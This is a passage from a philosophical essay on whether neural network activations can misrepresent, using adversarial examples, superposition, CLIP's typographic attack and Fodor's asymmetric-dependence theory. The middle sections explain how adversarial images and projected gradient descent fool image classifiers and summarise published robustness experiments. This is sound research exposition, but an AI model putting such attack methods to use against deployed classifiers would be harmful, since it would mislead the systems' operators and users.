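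Error correction does better here. Suppose we train the network on the third row, with "yes" as the right answer. We adjust only the last two weights, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 1. The weight on *p* moves from −0.99 to about −0.992, just enough to make the answer right, and the second row stays right too. The limit of 1/199 shrinks to about 1/250. The network has moved closer to testing for an exact match, which is a reason to say that its neurons were meant to represent matching.

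But the correction depends on the label, as it did with the hypothetical horse detector. A trainer who counted 0.504 and 0.5 as a match would have accepted the network's original answer.

### Yetman's case against requiring misrepresentation

These difficulties might suggest that an account of representation shouldn't require the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) defends an account without that requirement. On this account, an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it.

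Yetman's main argument is that correct representation doesn't explain success, nor misrepresentation failure, without further facts about how the system uses the representation. A person who reads an accurate map of Toronto normally will reliably find the way, but if they line up its compass backwards, they will reliably get lost, even though the map is the same. A map that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly is just as good as an accurate one for a driver who uses only highways.

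Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. Having a map of Toronto helps to explain how somebody gets from the railway station to a shopping centre, but also how they make any other journey in the city. If we specify what the map represents only for one journey, we lose this generality. Finally, Yetman points out that knowledge seems to be a kind of representation although nobody can know something false.

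The map examples are a good argument against Harding's test. If we corrected the side streets on the map that is accurate only about highways, the driver's journey wouldn't improve, so the test would detect no misrepresentation even though the map is wrong about almost everything. Mistakes can also cancel out. A driver who always confuses left and right will arrive safely with a mirror-image map, and correcting the map would send them the wrong way. A network could contain both kinds of error, and correcting a single activation wouldn't reveal either of them.

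These examples are much weaker as an argument against the criterion, which requires only that error be possible. Yetman describes the highways-only map as incorrect about the other streets. That makes sense only if the map has a content that the streets can fail to match, whether or not anybody drives down them. We say that someone knows something only when their belief is true, but the belief itself could have been false. Similarly, a correct alarm can't be a false alarm, but the same bell could have rung without a fire.

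Yetman wants to show that language models do more than look up memorised answers, and deliberately leaves open what they represent. Yetman may not need a standard of error for that. But the horse direction could meet all four conditions both for "horse" and for "horse or cow at night", so we could not use them to decide whether its firing on the cow was a mistake.

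## Deciding whether an adversarial example makes a network misrepresent

A researcher can also make the horse direction fire deliberately by altering a picture of something else. An *adversarial example* is an input altered to change a network's response, often too slightly for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes the most famous one. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda, and a network labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence, although people couldn't see any difference.

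Most people would call a network's response to an adversarial example a mistake. On the crude causal theory, the activation's content would instead widen to include whatever the change to the input added, as it did with the night cow. Experiments published since 2019 give this reading some support, because they suggest that many such changes add a pattern that really does correlate with the wrong label.

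### How a small change alters the classification

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the attacker's problem as finding the input *x*′ that minimises the distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) from the original *x*, subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′, where *f* is the classifier and *y*′ is the wrong label. They point out that the same calculation can explain a decision. A rejected loan applicant might learn from it that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have been enough, but for a photograph it gives a long list of brightness changes that people can't interpret.

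An invented linear classifier shows why the changes can be so small. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a weight, and adds up the results to get a score *s*:

*s* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + ... + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub> + *b*

As before, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>) is the probability of a horse.

1. The picture has 10,000 pixels. Half the weights are 0.05 and half are −0.05. A picture of a cow scores −2.2, so the probability is 0.10 and the detector doesn't fire.
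2. The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is that pixel's weight. The attacker therefore brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.
3. Together, the changes raise the score by 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5. The score is now 2.8, the probability is 0.94, and the detector fires.

No pixel has changed by more than 1 percent of the range from black to white. If the attacker had brightened or darkened each pixel by coin toss, the changes' effects on the score would mostly have cancelled out, and it would typically have moved by only about 0.05.

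Real networks aren't linear, so attackers usually repeat the calculation many times. In *projected gradient descent*, they change the picture slightly to make the wrong label more likely, undo any part of the total change that exceeds a fixed limit, and calculate the gradient again. This is much like training, except that it adjusts the picture instead of the weights.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving almost linearly around any given picture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues reply in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that this can't fully explain them, because less linear classifiers are no harder to fool.

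### Parrot neurons without parrots

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) studied how neurons inside a network respond to adversarial images. One neuron they describe seems to detect parrots in ordinary photographs but also fires on adversarial images of quite different things. They measured how many neurons matched a concept that people had marked in the images, such as an object or part of one.

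| Network | Concepts | Neurons that match, ordinary images | Neurons that match, adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Objects | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| VGG-16 | Parts | 10.2% | 3.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Objects | 33.8% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Parts | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| AlexNet | Objects | 17.2% | 10.2% |
| AlexNet | Parts | 6.6% | 5.5% |

The mountain neuron discussed earlier correctly detected a mountain, and only the label "Alpine ibex" was wrong. But when a parrot neuron fires without a parrot in the image, the neuron itself seems to be wrong.

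Dong and colleagues instead call such neurons ambiguous, which is closer to giving them disjunctive content. They define a neuron's consistency with a concept as Pr(image contains the concept | neuron fires). This is precision, which depends on the collection of images. The parrot neuron may have high precision on ordinary photographs. It will have low precision on images made to fool the network, whether it means "parrot" and is often wrong or means something wider. Browne and Swift face the same difficulty. They say that whether a unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with whiskers, so they would have to say which images count.

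Dong and colleagues also trained new versions of the networks to respond to an altered image much as they did to the original. This raised the share of neurons that matched objects in adversarial images from 6.4 to 17.4 percent in VGG-16, but only from 6.1 to 6.8 percent in ResNet-18. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 68 to 63 percent in VGG-16 and from 66 to 54 percent in ResNet-18. Some of the responses that this training discouraged may therefore have been useful.

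### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples often work because networks detect real patterns that people can't see. They define a *feature* as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, the label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature is *useful* if

E[*y* × *f*(*x*)] > 0

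where E is the average over pictures from the same source as the training data. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change δ to every picture:

E[min<sub>δ</sub> *y* × *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 and agrees with the label on 90 percent of pictures, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can shift it by at most 0.3, its usefulness under attack is 0.5, so it is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 2, its usefulness drops to −1.2, so it points to the wrong class.

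To find out whether networks rely on non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built four new training sets from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

1. For the *robust set*, they first trained a network to resist attacks by training it on altered pictures with the correct labels, a method called *adversarial training*. For each photograph, they then took another photograph at random and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations in this network's last hidden layer. The result received the first photograph's label.
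2. They built the *non-robust set* in the same way, but with an ordinary network.
3. For the *random-label set*, they picked a class at random for each photograph, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it accordingly.
4. The *shifted-label set* was similar, except that each class always became the next one on the list. Frogs became "horse" and horses became "ship".

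They trained new networks on these sets in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They also tested the networks trained on the first two sets under adversarial attack.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| Original photographs, adversarial training | 90.8% | 70.9% |
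| Robust set | 85.4% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.0% |

The robust set gave a network some resistance without any adversarial training, so the vulnerability comes partly from the data.

Every picture labelled "horse" in the shifted-label set looked like a frog to a person. Somebody who learned from these pictures would call frogs "horse" and horses "ship". Yet the network trained on them classified 43.7 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, when guessing would have given 10 percent. The network trained on the random-label set classified 63.3 percent correctly. On a version of ImageNet with nine classes, the figures were 64.4 percent for shifted labels and 87.9 percent for random labels. The invisible changes that made a frog count as a horse must therefore have included patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of horses.

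Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the random-label result has a weakness, because an attack can also shift a robust feature slightly towards the new label. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, and the attack gives it a usefulness of 0.1. If cats and dogs swap labels, its usefulness is −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, so a network trained on it would learn the wrong answers. Using only robust features, Goh reached 23.5 percent accuracy from the random-label set but 6.8 percent, worse than guessing, from the shifted-label set. The shifted-label result is therefore much stronger evidence, even though its accuracy is lower.

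Another objection, from Eric Wallace, is that the new network might just be copying what the old one had learned from correct labels. The original team largely agrees in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), but replies that the old network could pass on only features that work on new photographs. They give the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels green pictures "frog". A second network trained on those labels would learn the same association and label some real frogs correctly.

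The green background is a spurious feature, so the illustration also shows the limits of the result. A useful feature in this sense is any feature that correlates with the labels, including the copyright tag on the PASCAL horse photographs. A network trained on tagged cars labelled "horse" could recognise the tagged horses in the test set, but this would not show that a tagged car is a horse.

Suppose the horse direction fires on an altered frog because the change added a pattern *P* that usually occurs with horses. As with the tag, the firing is correct if the direction means "*P*" and an error if it means "horse", and the labels people gave the training pictures are a reason to prefer "horse". Ilyas and colleagues give good evidence that the direction responds to more than noise, but the response could still be an error. Unlike the tag, *P* might be part of how horses look, such as a fine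 texture in their coats.

### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

Some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced them by making one network wrong while keeping others right. The method adjusts a picture to minimise

*L*(*f*, *x*, wrong label) + average of *L*(*f*<sub>i</sub>, *x*, correct label)

where *L* is the loss, *f* is the network under attack, and the *f*<sub>i</sub> are ten networks of the same design that started training from different random weights. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with the results.

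| Test | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fools the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Same attack fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the altered pictures gives correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Network trained on the altered pictures gives shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's pictures usually labelled frogs "horse" and horses "ship", as a person taught from the same pictures would have. It learned nothing from the altered frogs that helped it recognise real horses.

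These examples are the best candidates for misrepresentation. The wider content would have to be something like "horse or one of the pixel arrangements that set off this particular network". Responding to those arrangements didn't help the network during training, and other networks that learned the same task don't respond to them. A theory based on selected function therefore gives good reason to exclude them from the content, as it did with the night cow. The activation also arose from a picture through the network's usual processing, and the later layers treated it like any other "horse". This counts against the objection that the activation represents nothing because the attacker more or less set it by hand.

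Nakkiran also showed that such errors can arise when the data contain no fragile patterns. The pictures were all black or all white with slight noise, and 10 percent had the wrong label. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a large network until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of only 0.01 then altered its answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust earlier in training, before it memorised the wrong labels.

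Nakkiran's objection to the definition of a non-robust feature resembles the disjunction problem. For every robust feature, one can define a non-robust one that has the same value on every picture in the data and differs only on altered pictures. The data can't settle which of the two a network has learned, just as training pictures without night cows couldn't settle whether a network had learned "horse" or "horse or night cow". Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows some contrived combinations, but point out that these would not have produced the shifted-label result.

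The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Engstrom and colleagues say they meant to claim only that fixing bugs will not get rid of all adversarial examples, not that adversarial examples can't be bugs.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated both experiments and estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different starting weights. They measured how much the change to a picture altered these four networks' average output, and divided this by the typical difference in output between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the other networks hardly responded, so the example is a bug peculiar to one network, while a score near 1 means that they responded as though the object had changed.

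| Largest change to a pixel | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

With the smallest changes, attacks failed on two-thirds of the pictures, and most of the successful attacks exploited bugs. With larger changes, nearly all successful attacks also affected the other networks. The cutoff of 0.10 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues think there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

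They also found that bugs are fragile. When they slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured pictures made by Nakkiran's method, the network went back to the original label about 86 percent of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label about 95 percent of the time. Training the network to be less sensitive to small changes in its weights cut the share of bugs at the smallest attack size from 64.3 to 27.8 percent, but did not make the other kind of attack any harder. This is good evidence that the two kinds have different causes.

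### Lens flares and migraines

Buckner thinks the debate has overlooked a third possibility, the *artefact*, which is a pattern that arises from the way a system processes its input. We can work out from a lens flare in a photograph where the light source was and how bright it was, but the flare's shape and colour depend as much on the lens as on the light. Buckner used to get a migraine aura, a jagged, shimmering shape in the visual field, when cycling through a particular forest in Germany on sunny days. During that period the aura was a perfect sign of the forest, but it would be odd to call it a feature of the forest.

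If the horse direction responds to an artefact, its activation may carry information about horses even though the picture contains no horse-like pattern. Whether this is an error depends on how the rest of the network uses the activation. Somebody who uses a lens flare to locate the sun makes no mistake, but a *Star Trek* viewer who mistakes a lens flare for a phaser beam does. So calling something an "artefact" describes where the response comes from but doesn't settle what the response represents. The possibility of artefacts removes one argument for the accurate reading, because a response can be useful for prediction without corresponding to anything in the object.

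Buckner warns against dismissing patterns just because people can't see them. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to us. He recommends looking for the same pattern with many different methods, since an artefact of one method is less likely to turn up in the others. Crawford and colleagues varied only the starting weights, so their test could miss an artefact shared by every network of that design. Ilyas and colleagues reduced this risk by training five different designs on the shifted-label pictures. The original adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures.

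Buckner also suggests that there is usually no truth about what an adversarial example depicts, because somebody generated it artificially. This is plausible for pictures that a computer builds from nothing, but less convincing for the altered photograph of a panda. If a photograph shows whatever played the right part in producing it, as with Judy and her twin, then the altered photograph still shows a panda, and the label "gibbon" is false.

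### Interference between stored features

Superposition, which packs more features into a network than it has neurons, may be one source of artefacts. If feature *i* has direction **v**<sub>i</sub> and strength *a*<sub>i</sub>, and all the directions have length 1, then the activation **h** measured along direction *j* is

**v**<sub>j</sub> · **h** = *a*<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub>(**v**<sub>j</sub> · **v**<sub>i</sub>)

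The sum on the right is interference from other features. Suppose the horse direction has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 other directions and fires when its total input exceeds 1. An ordinary picture without a horse might activate three of the 50 at a strength of 1, which adds 3 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.3 adds 50 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.5, so the direction fires even though the horse feature is at zero.

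In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this with small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 hidden units. The more features a network stored, the easier it generally was to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as the resistant ones.

Their evidence from a full-sized image network, ResNet-18, is less direct, because nobody can yet control how much superposition such a network has. They used sparse autoencoders to count the active latents in its final stage. The average was 126 for ordinary images, 351 for images altered by projected gradient descent, and 128 for images altered by a simpler, one-step attack. Interference would explain the large increase under projected gradient descent, but an autoencoder might also need more latents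 to rebuild any unusual activation.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task in which each class has its own input numbers and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. After an attack, they could confirm that the network was wrong by adding up the numbers again and checking that the correct answer hadn't changed.

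The attacks that a computer found were almost identical to the best possible attack worked out from the overlaps between features, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. This close match is unsurprising, because in a linear network the best attack on the difference between two scores follows the gradient of that difference, and so does the computer's search. The two should therefore nearly agree even without superposition.

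As the features in two networks became more similarly arranged, the share of attacks on one that transferred to the other rose from 5 to 98 percent. Correlations in the training data shape this arrangement, so networks trained on similar data can have the same weak points. Stevinson and colleagues also report that attacks on image classifiers have the structure they predicted. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

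If Gorton and Lewis are right, an attack that fools several networks is weaker evidence of a real pattern in the picture than it first seemed, because the networks may be making the same mistake for the same reason. They suggest that interference could also explain the mislabelled-picture experiments, because an altered frog picture contains overlapping combinations of features that are useful for recognising horses. The network might then be correctly registering faint traces of many features while the horse direction, which adds up their overlaps, falsely signals a horse. In that case, the accurate reading would be right about the weak activations and the error reading about the horse direction.

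### Whether people perceive the same patterns

Some studies suggest that people can perceive some of what networks respond to. Buckner describes a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures in ways that could mislead people who saw them only briefly. In one example, a cat looked like a dog. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone showed people images that looked like nonsense but networks had labelled confidently. When they were asked which label a computer would choose, people did better than chance on most of the images.

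Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks judge what things look like much as people do, but can't distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is. A person can see a dog in a cloud without believing a dog is there. If a network can't make this distinction, perhaps its activation means only "looks like a dog", in which case it is correct about the cloud.

However, guessing a computer's answer from a list of options is easier than seeing the object without help, because people could succeed by noticing one telltale colour or texture. The results are also of little use for the panda, since people can't see any difference between the original and the altered picture. They support the "looks like" reading for nonsense images and for pictures that mislead people at a glance, but not for changes that people can't detect.

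### An apple labelled "iPod"

People can fool CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, without using gradients or knowing its weights. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues stuck a note with the handwritten word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a *typographic attack*. They had also found neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its name, including one that fired for spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider".

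Suppose CLIP has a neuron that fires for horses and for the written word "horse", and somebody hangs a sign saying "horse" on a cow. The neuron might have any of these contents:

| Content | Is the firing on the cow correct? |
|---|---|
| "There is a horse" | No |
| "There is a horse or the word 'horse'" | Yes |
| "This picture has to do with horses" | Yes |
| "People would mention horses in the caption" | Probably, if they would mention the sign |

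CLIP's training favours the last two, because a caption for a photograph of a sign often repeats what is on the sign. Responding to the word would therefore have helped directly, even with no real horse nearby, whereas the copyright tag helped only because it appeared with horses. The captions also give a horse and its name something in common that can be described without "or", as "thing that people caption with 'pool'" did for swimming pools and billiard tables.

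The reading "there is a horse" still has some support, because people rely on labels too. Someone who reads "sugar" on a jar of salt and puts the salt in their tea has a false belief, even though trusting labels is usually sensible. If CLIP's neuron uses a written name as evidence that the thing is present, then its firing on the cow falsely represents that a horse is present, because somebody gave the cow a false label.

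The rest of CLIP's behavior could help decide between these readings. A researcher could give it the captions "a horse", "a cow" and "a cow wearing a sign that says 'horse'". If CLIP scores the long caption highest, it has distinguished the animal from the word, and the neuron's firing was probably a correct response to the word. The wrong classification would then come from offering only "horse" and "cow" as options. If CLIP still scores "a horse" highest, and does the same when a real horse replaces the sign, there is more reason to think that the neuron's firing stands for a horse and is false.

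### Which examples count as errors

It would be wrong to give all these cases the same verdict, because the altered pictures set off the activation for different reasons.

| What sets off the horse direction | How to recognise it | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| A weak point in one network | Newly trained networks don't respond, and can't learn about horses from the altered pictures | A false "horse" |
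| An invisible pattern that goes with horses | Networks of other designs can learn to recognise horses from the altered pictures | Correct if it means the pattern, but false if training used the pattern as a sign of horses |
| Interference | Many other features rise slightly, and the attack works on networks with a similar arrangement of features | A false "horse", though the weaker activations may be correct |
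| The written word "horse" | The response remains when there is only the word | Correct if it means "to do with horses", but false if it means that a horse is there |

One picture can also belong in several rows. An ordinary attack makes whichever changes raise the score fastest, so it may add a little of a real pattern, exploit some interference and find a weak point specific to that network. Removing each part of the change separately would show how much it contributed. If the direction stops firing only when the real pattern is removed, that supports reading the activation as accurate, but if the pattern alone is too weak to make the direction fire, that supports reading it as an error.

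## Fodor's asymmetric dependence and the objections to it

Fodor thought he could solve the disjunction problem without asking what a state is for or how it came about. He published his solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in *A Theory of Content* (1990). On his account, cows at night activate the horse direction only because horses do, and horses would still activate it if cows did not. Because of this asymmetry, the direction represents only horses.

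On this theory, the direction means "horse" if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that horses make the direction fire.
2. Other things, such as cows at night, sometimes make it fire too.
3. Those other links depend on the link with horses, and the link with horses does not depend on them.

The second condition describes what Fodor calls *robustness*. A symbol keeps its meaning whatever causes it. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, gives the example of somebody who remembers an old western and starts thinking about horses. No horse caused the thought, but it is still about horses and involves no mistake. Fodor can likewise say that the question about saddles raises the horse direction only because horses do.

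Fodor offers the conditions as sufficient but not necessary for content, so a state that fails them might still get content in some other way. Mariano's *Double Disjunctivitis* lists a further condition from the 1990 version, that horses have actually caused some of the firings.

The third condition describes asymmetric dependence. Rønning's everyday example is that riding a bike depends on having one, but having a bike doesn't depend on riding it. For the horse direction, we can express the dependence as two counterfactuals:

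(H) If horses did not make the direction fire, cows at night would not make it fire either.

(C) If cows at night did not make the direction fire, horses would not make it fire either.

The theory requires (H) to be true and (C) to be false. In the noise-removing network, (H) is plausible because a cow at night makes the direction fire through its horse-like outline, and a network that did not respond to horses would probably not respond to that outline either. (C) seems false because the network could learn to tell cows apart by their horns and still respond to horses. If both judgements are right, the direction means "horse" and its firing on the cow is an error.

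The theory also allows contents that really are disjunctive. Cummins explains that in such cases neither link depends asymmetrically on the other. For example, the neuron for cats and cars would probably keep responding to either one if it stopped responding to the other.

### Laws, timing and history

The dependence holds between laws, not between single events. A cow can make the direction fire at night when no horse is nearby, but the general tendency of night cows to make it fire depends on horses' tendency to do so. Hilary Putnam, who criticises the theory in *A Theory of Reference*, explains that Fodor has in mind laws like those of geology, which hold other things being equal. The 240 horses that failed to make the direction fire therefore don't refute the law about horses.

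Fodor considers such laws more basic than counterfactuals. In a passage Rønning quotes, he says that one can know that a law connects two properties without having much idea which counterfactuals it makes true. So (H) and (C) are evidence of the dependence but do not define it.

Fodor also requires the dependence to hold at a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at food and then learned to salivate at a bell. The bell came to have its effect only because food already had one, but salivation doesn't mean "food". Fodor's requirement rules out this case because, if food stopped making a trained dog salivate, the bell would still do so at that moment. Similarly, a network might learn to recognise horses by first learning to recognise zebras. That history wouldn't make its horse direction mean "zebra" unless breaking the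 link with zebras today would also break the link with horses.

Fodor's three conditions don't involve functions or training, unlike teleosemantics and Dretske's theory, which relies on a learning period. This also avoids the trouble that Buckner's theory had with a network and its frozen copy, because two networks with the same weights and surroundings would satisfy the same conditions. However, the 1990 version brings in a little history by requiring that horses have caused some firings. Fodor used this requirement to deal with lookalikes.

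### Why one link would depend on another

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Seager, Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, Charles Wallis, and Martha Gibson all objected in the 1990s that Fodor doesn't explain why the asymmetry exists. A thought about dogs is, physically, a set of chemical events in the brain, and Fodor needs to explain why foxes can cause those events only because dogs can. He can't give the natural answer, that the events mean "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, because he wants to use the dependence to explain what the events mean.

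Fodor has a reply of sorts in *Psychosemantics*. Discussing how a symbol comes to track protons, he argues that a theory of content needs only the link between the symbol and protons, whatever mechanism produces it. Cummins thinks this identifies representation without explaining it. He compares it to defining caloric, the heat fluid of early chemistry, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove.

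The objection seems less serious for networks, where we can often describe the mechanism without mentioning meaning. For example, a cow seen at night activates the same outline-detecting parts of the network that horses do. However, this shared route explains only why the two links are connected, not why the cow link depends on the horse link rather than the reverse.

Adams and Aizawa also pointed out that some causes bypass the shared route. A surgeon with a microelectrode could presumably trigger almost any brain event, whether or not dogs could. That link doesn't depend on dogs, so hardly any brain state would meet the third condition. The same problem arises when a researcher directly pushes a network's activation along the horse direction past its threshold. The best available reply is probably to count only causes that act through the senses, or through a network's input. But Fodor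 would have to justify this restriction without saying that the input is how the system is meant to get its information, since that would reintroduce function.

### Dependence that runs both ways

If horses and night cows both make the direction fire by way of a horse-like outline, there are several places where the links could break. Cummins works through them for mice and shrews, and his analysis carries over to horses and cows:

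| What changes | Do horses make it fire? | Do night cows make it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| The outline no longer makes the direction fire | No | No |
| Horses no longer produce the outline | No | Yes |
| Night cows no longer produce the outline | Yes | No |

We have to imagine the change in the top row to make (H) true and the change in the bottom row to make (C) false. Cummins objects that no single way of breaking the links gives Fodor both results. He admits he has no decisive answer to someone who simply accepts this, but he finds it hard to believe that a state means "mouse" because of such a contrived pair of conditions.

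Fodor's position is stronger than Cummins allows. We normally judge a counterfactual by imagining the smallest change that would make its "if" clause true. Both results follow from this rule if the bottom row is the smallest change, the top row is larger and the middle row is the largest. This order is plausible for cows at night, because a floodlight might be enough to stop a cow looking like a horse, but a horse would have to become a very different animal to stop looking like one.

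It is much less believable for mules, which look like horses in any light. Changing how mules look is about as large a change as changing how horses look. If both changes are smaller than the one in the top row, the direction could stop firing for horses but still fire for mules, so the mule version of (H) is false. If both are larger, the direction would stop firing for horses and mules at the same time, so the mule version of (C) is true. The dependence is not asymmetric in either case.

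Cummins also describes a tribe that needs mice for a potion, whose children learn to catch them by practising on shrews. One child, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse. Her internal symbol responds to shrews only because the tribe wants mice, and it would respond to mice only because she has practised on shrews. Each link depends on the other, but Cummins thinks the symbol clearly means "mouse". Fodor replies that only her present dispositions count, which Cummins calls ad hoc. The restriction seems reasonable, because Pavlov's dogs give an independent reason for it, but it doesn't obviously make Broomhilda's symbol mean "mouse", since she wouldn't recognise a mouse if she saw one and the animals she can actually catch are shrews.

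Putnam finds the same difficulty with words. Pictures of cats make people say "cat", and Fodor needs this link to depend on the link between cats and the word, and not the other way round. But if pictures of cats stopped prompting the word, the most likely reason might be that most people no longer knew what cats looked like, and then cats wouldn't prompt it either. Putnam grants that Fodor could reply that cats would still *sometimes* prompt it, for instance among biologists. He thinks "soldier" is a harder case, because people who pretend to be soldiers will prompt others to use the word as long as it keeps its meaning. If pretenders stopped prompting it, that would probably be because its meaning had changed, and then real soldiers would stop prompting it too.

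Some dependences even run in the wrong direction. The past behaviour of English speakers contributes to every present use of the word "cat". If English speakers had never used the word, cats wouldn't prompt it, but if cats didn't prompt it, the past behaviour of English speakers still could. If every contributing cause counted, "cat" would therefore mean the past behaviour of English speakers, and a horse direction would likewise mean the training run that produced it. Putnam accepts that Fodor doesn't intend this and is using the ordinary notion of a cause. In that ordinary sense, we say that a stuck valve caused a pressure cooker to explode and don't mention that the pot had no holes. But which factors we call causes depends on what interests us, and Putnam argues that Fodor has therefore assumed some of the aboutness he wanted to explain.

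Perfect lookalikes are the clearest case of dependence in both directions. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once couldn't tell apart. If jadeite hadn't made them think of jade, nephrite wouldn't have either, and vice versa. Adams and Aizawa concluded that on Fodor's theory the thought couldn't mean "jadeite" or "nephrite". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it couldn't mean "jade" either, because its links with jade, jadeite and nephrite all break together.

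Boghossian imagines a substance called ABC, which people could tell apart from water only inside a black hole, where nobody could survive. He thinks "water" plainly doesn't apply to ABC, even though no possible training could teach anyone to distinguish the two. Fodor responded with the requirement about actual causes. If all the ABC is on Pluto, it has never made anybody say "water", so it isn't part of the word's meaning.

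Boghossian answers that, under this requirement, no simple symbol can mean "unicorn", since no unicorn has ever caused one. The requirement also fails if there are traces of ABC in our lakes, because ABC would then have caused some uses of "water" but would still be an impurity, as iron pyrites is in a sample of gold. This second answer is the more damaging for networks. If a few cows in the training pictures had produced exactly the same pixels as horses, those cows would have actually caused firings, and no version of the network could have told them from horses.

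### Pixels instead of horses

Fodor himself discussed the objection that a state might mean a nearer cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out for a simplified case in which dogs affect a person through a single kind of image on the retina. For a network that receives horses as a single pixel pattern *P*, the argument goes like this:

1. It is a law that *P* makes the direction fire.
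2. If *P* did not make the direction fire, horses would not either, because they have no other way of affecting it.
3. If horses did not make the direction fire, *P* still could. Horses might have come to look different while the network stayed the same.
4. The link with horses therefore depends on the link with *P*, and not the other way round. By Fodor's conditions, the direction means *P*.

The firing on a night cow that produces *P* would then be correct.

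Fodor replies that no single pattern plays this role. Someone who knows enough can recognize a cow from the slightest glimpse or smell, so the list of patterns that might lead to a thought about cows is endless. He holds that a simple symbol can't mean an endless list. Boghossian has doubts about this reply but accepts it for the sake of argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further problem that arises when many patterns can cause the state. If dogs looked and sounded different, they might no longer cause the state, though each pattern still could. And if one pattern, such as a certain view of a dog, stopped causing the state, dogs could still cause it by barking. No link is then basic enough for all the others to depend on it, so the conditions give the state no content.

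The endless-list reply is also weaker for an image classifier than for a person. A classifier has no store of beliefs that would let any stimulus count as a sign of a horse, and its set of possible inputs is fixed. The number of possible images with 100 by 100 pixels and 256 shades of grey is finite, about 10<sup>24,082</sup>, and the weights determine exactly which of them make the direction fire. Fodor could still say that the set of images that do so is too unnatural to appear in a law, but he would then be relying on a restriction to natural properties, which has the same difficulties as in Rupert's theory.

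### Content where there is none

Everything has causes, so a theory that builds meaning out of causes may imply that everything means something. Fodor called this *pansemanticism* and thought his conditions avoided it. In one of his examples, which Rønning discusses, fires cause smoke and smoke makes people say "smoke", so uses of the word carry information about fire. If fires stopped producing smoke, smoke would still make people say the word. But if smoke stopped making people say it, fires would no longer make them say it either. The word's link with fire depends on its link with smoke, so the word means "smoke".

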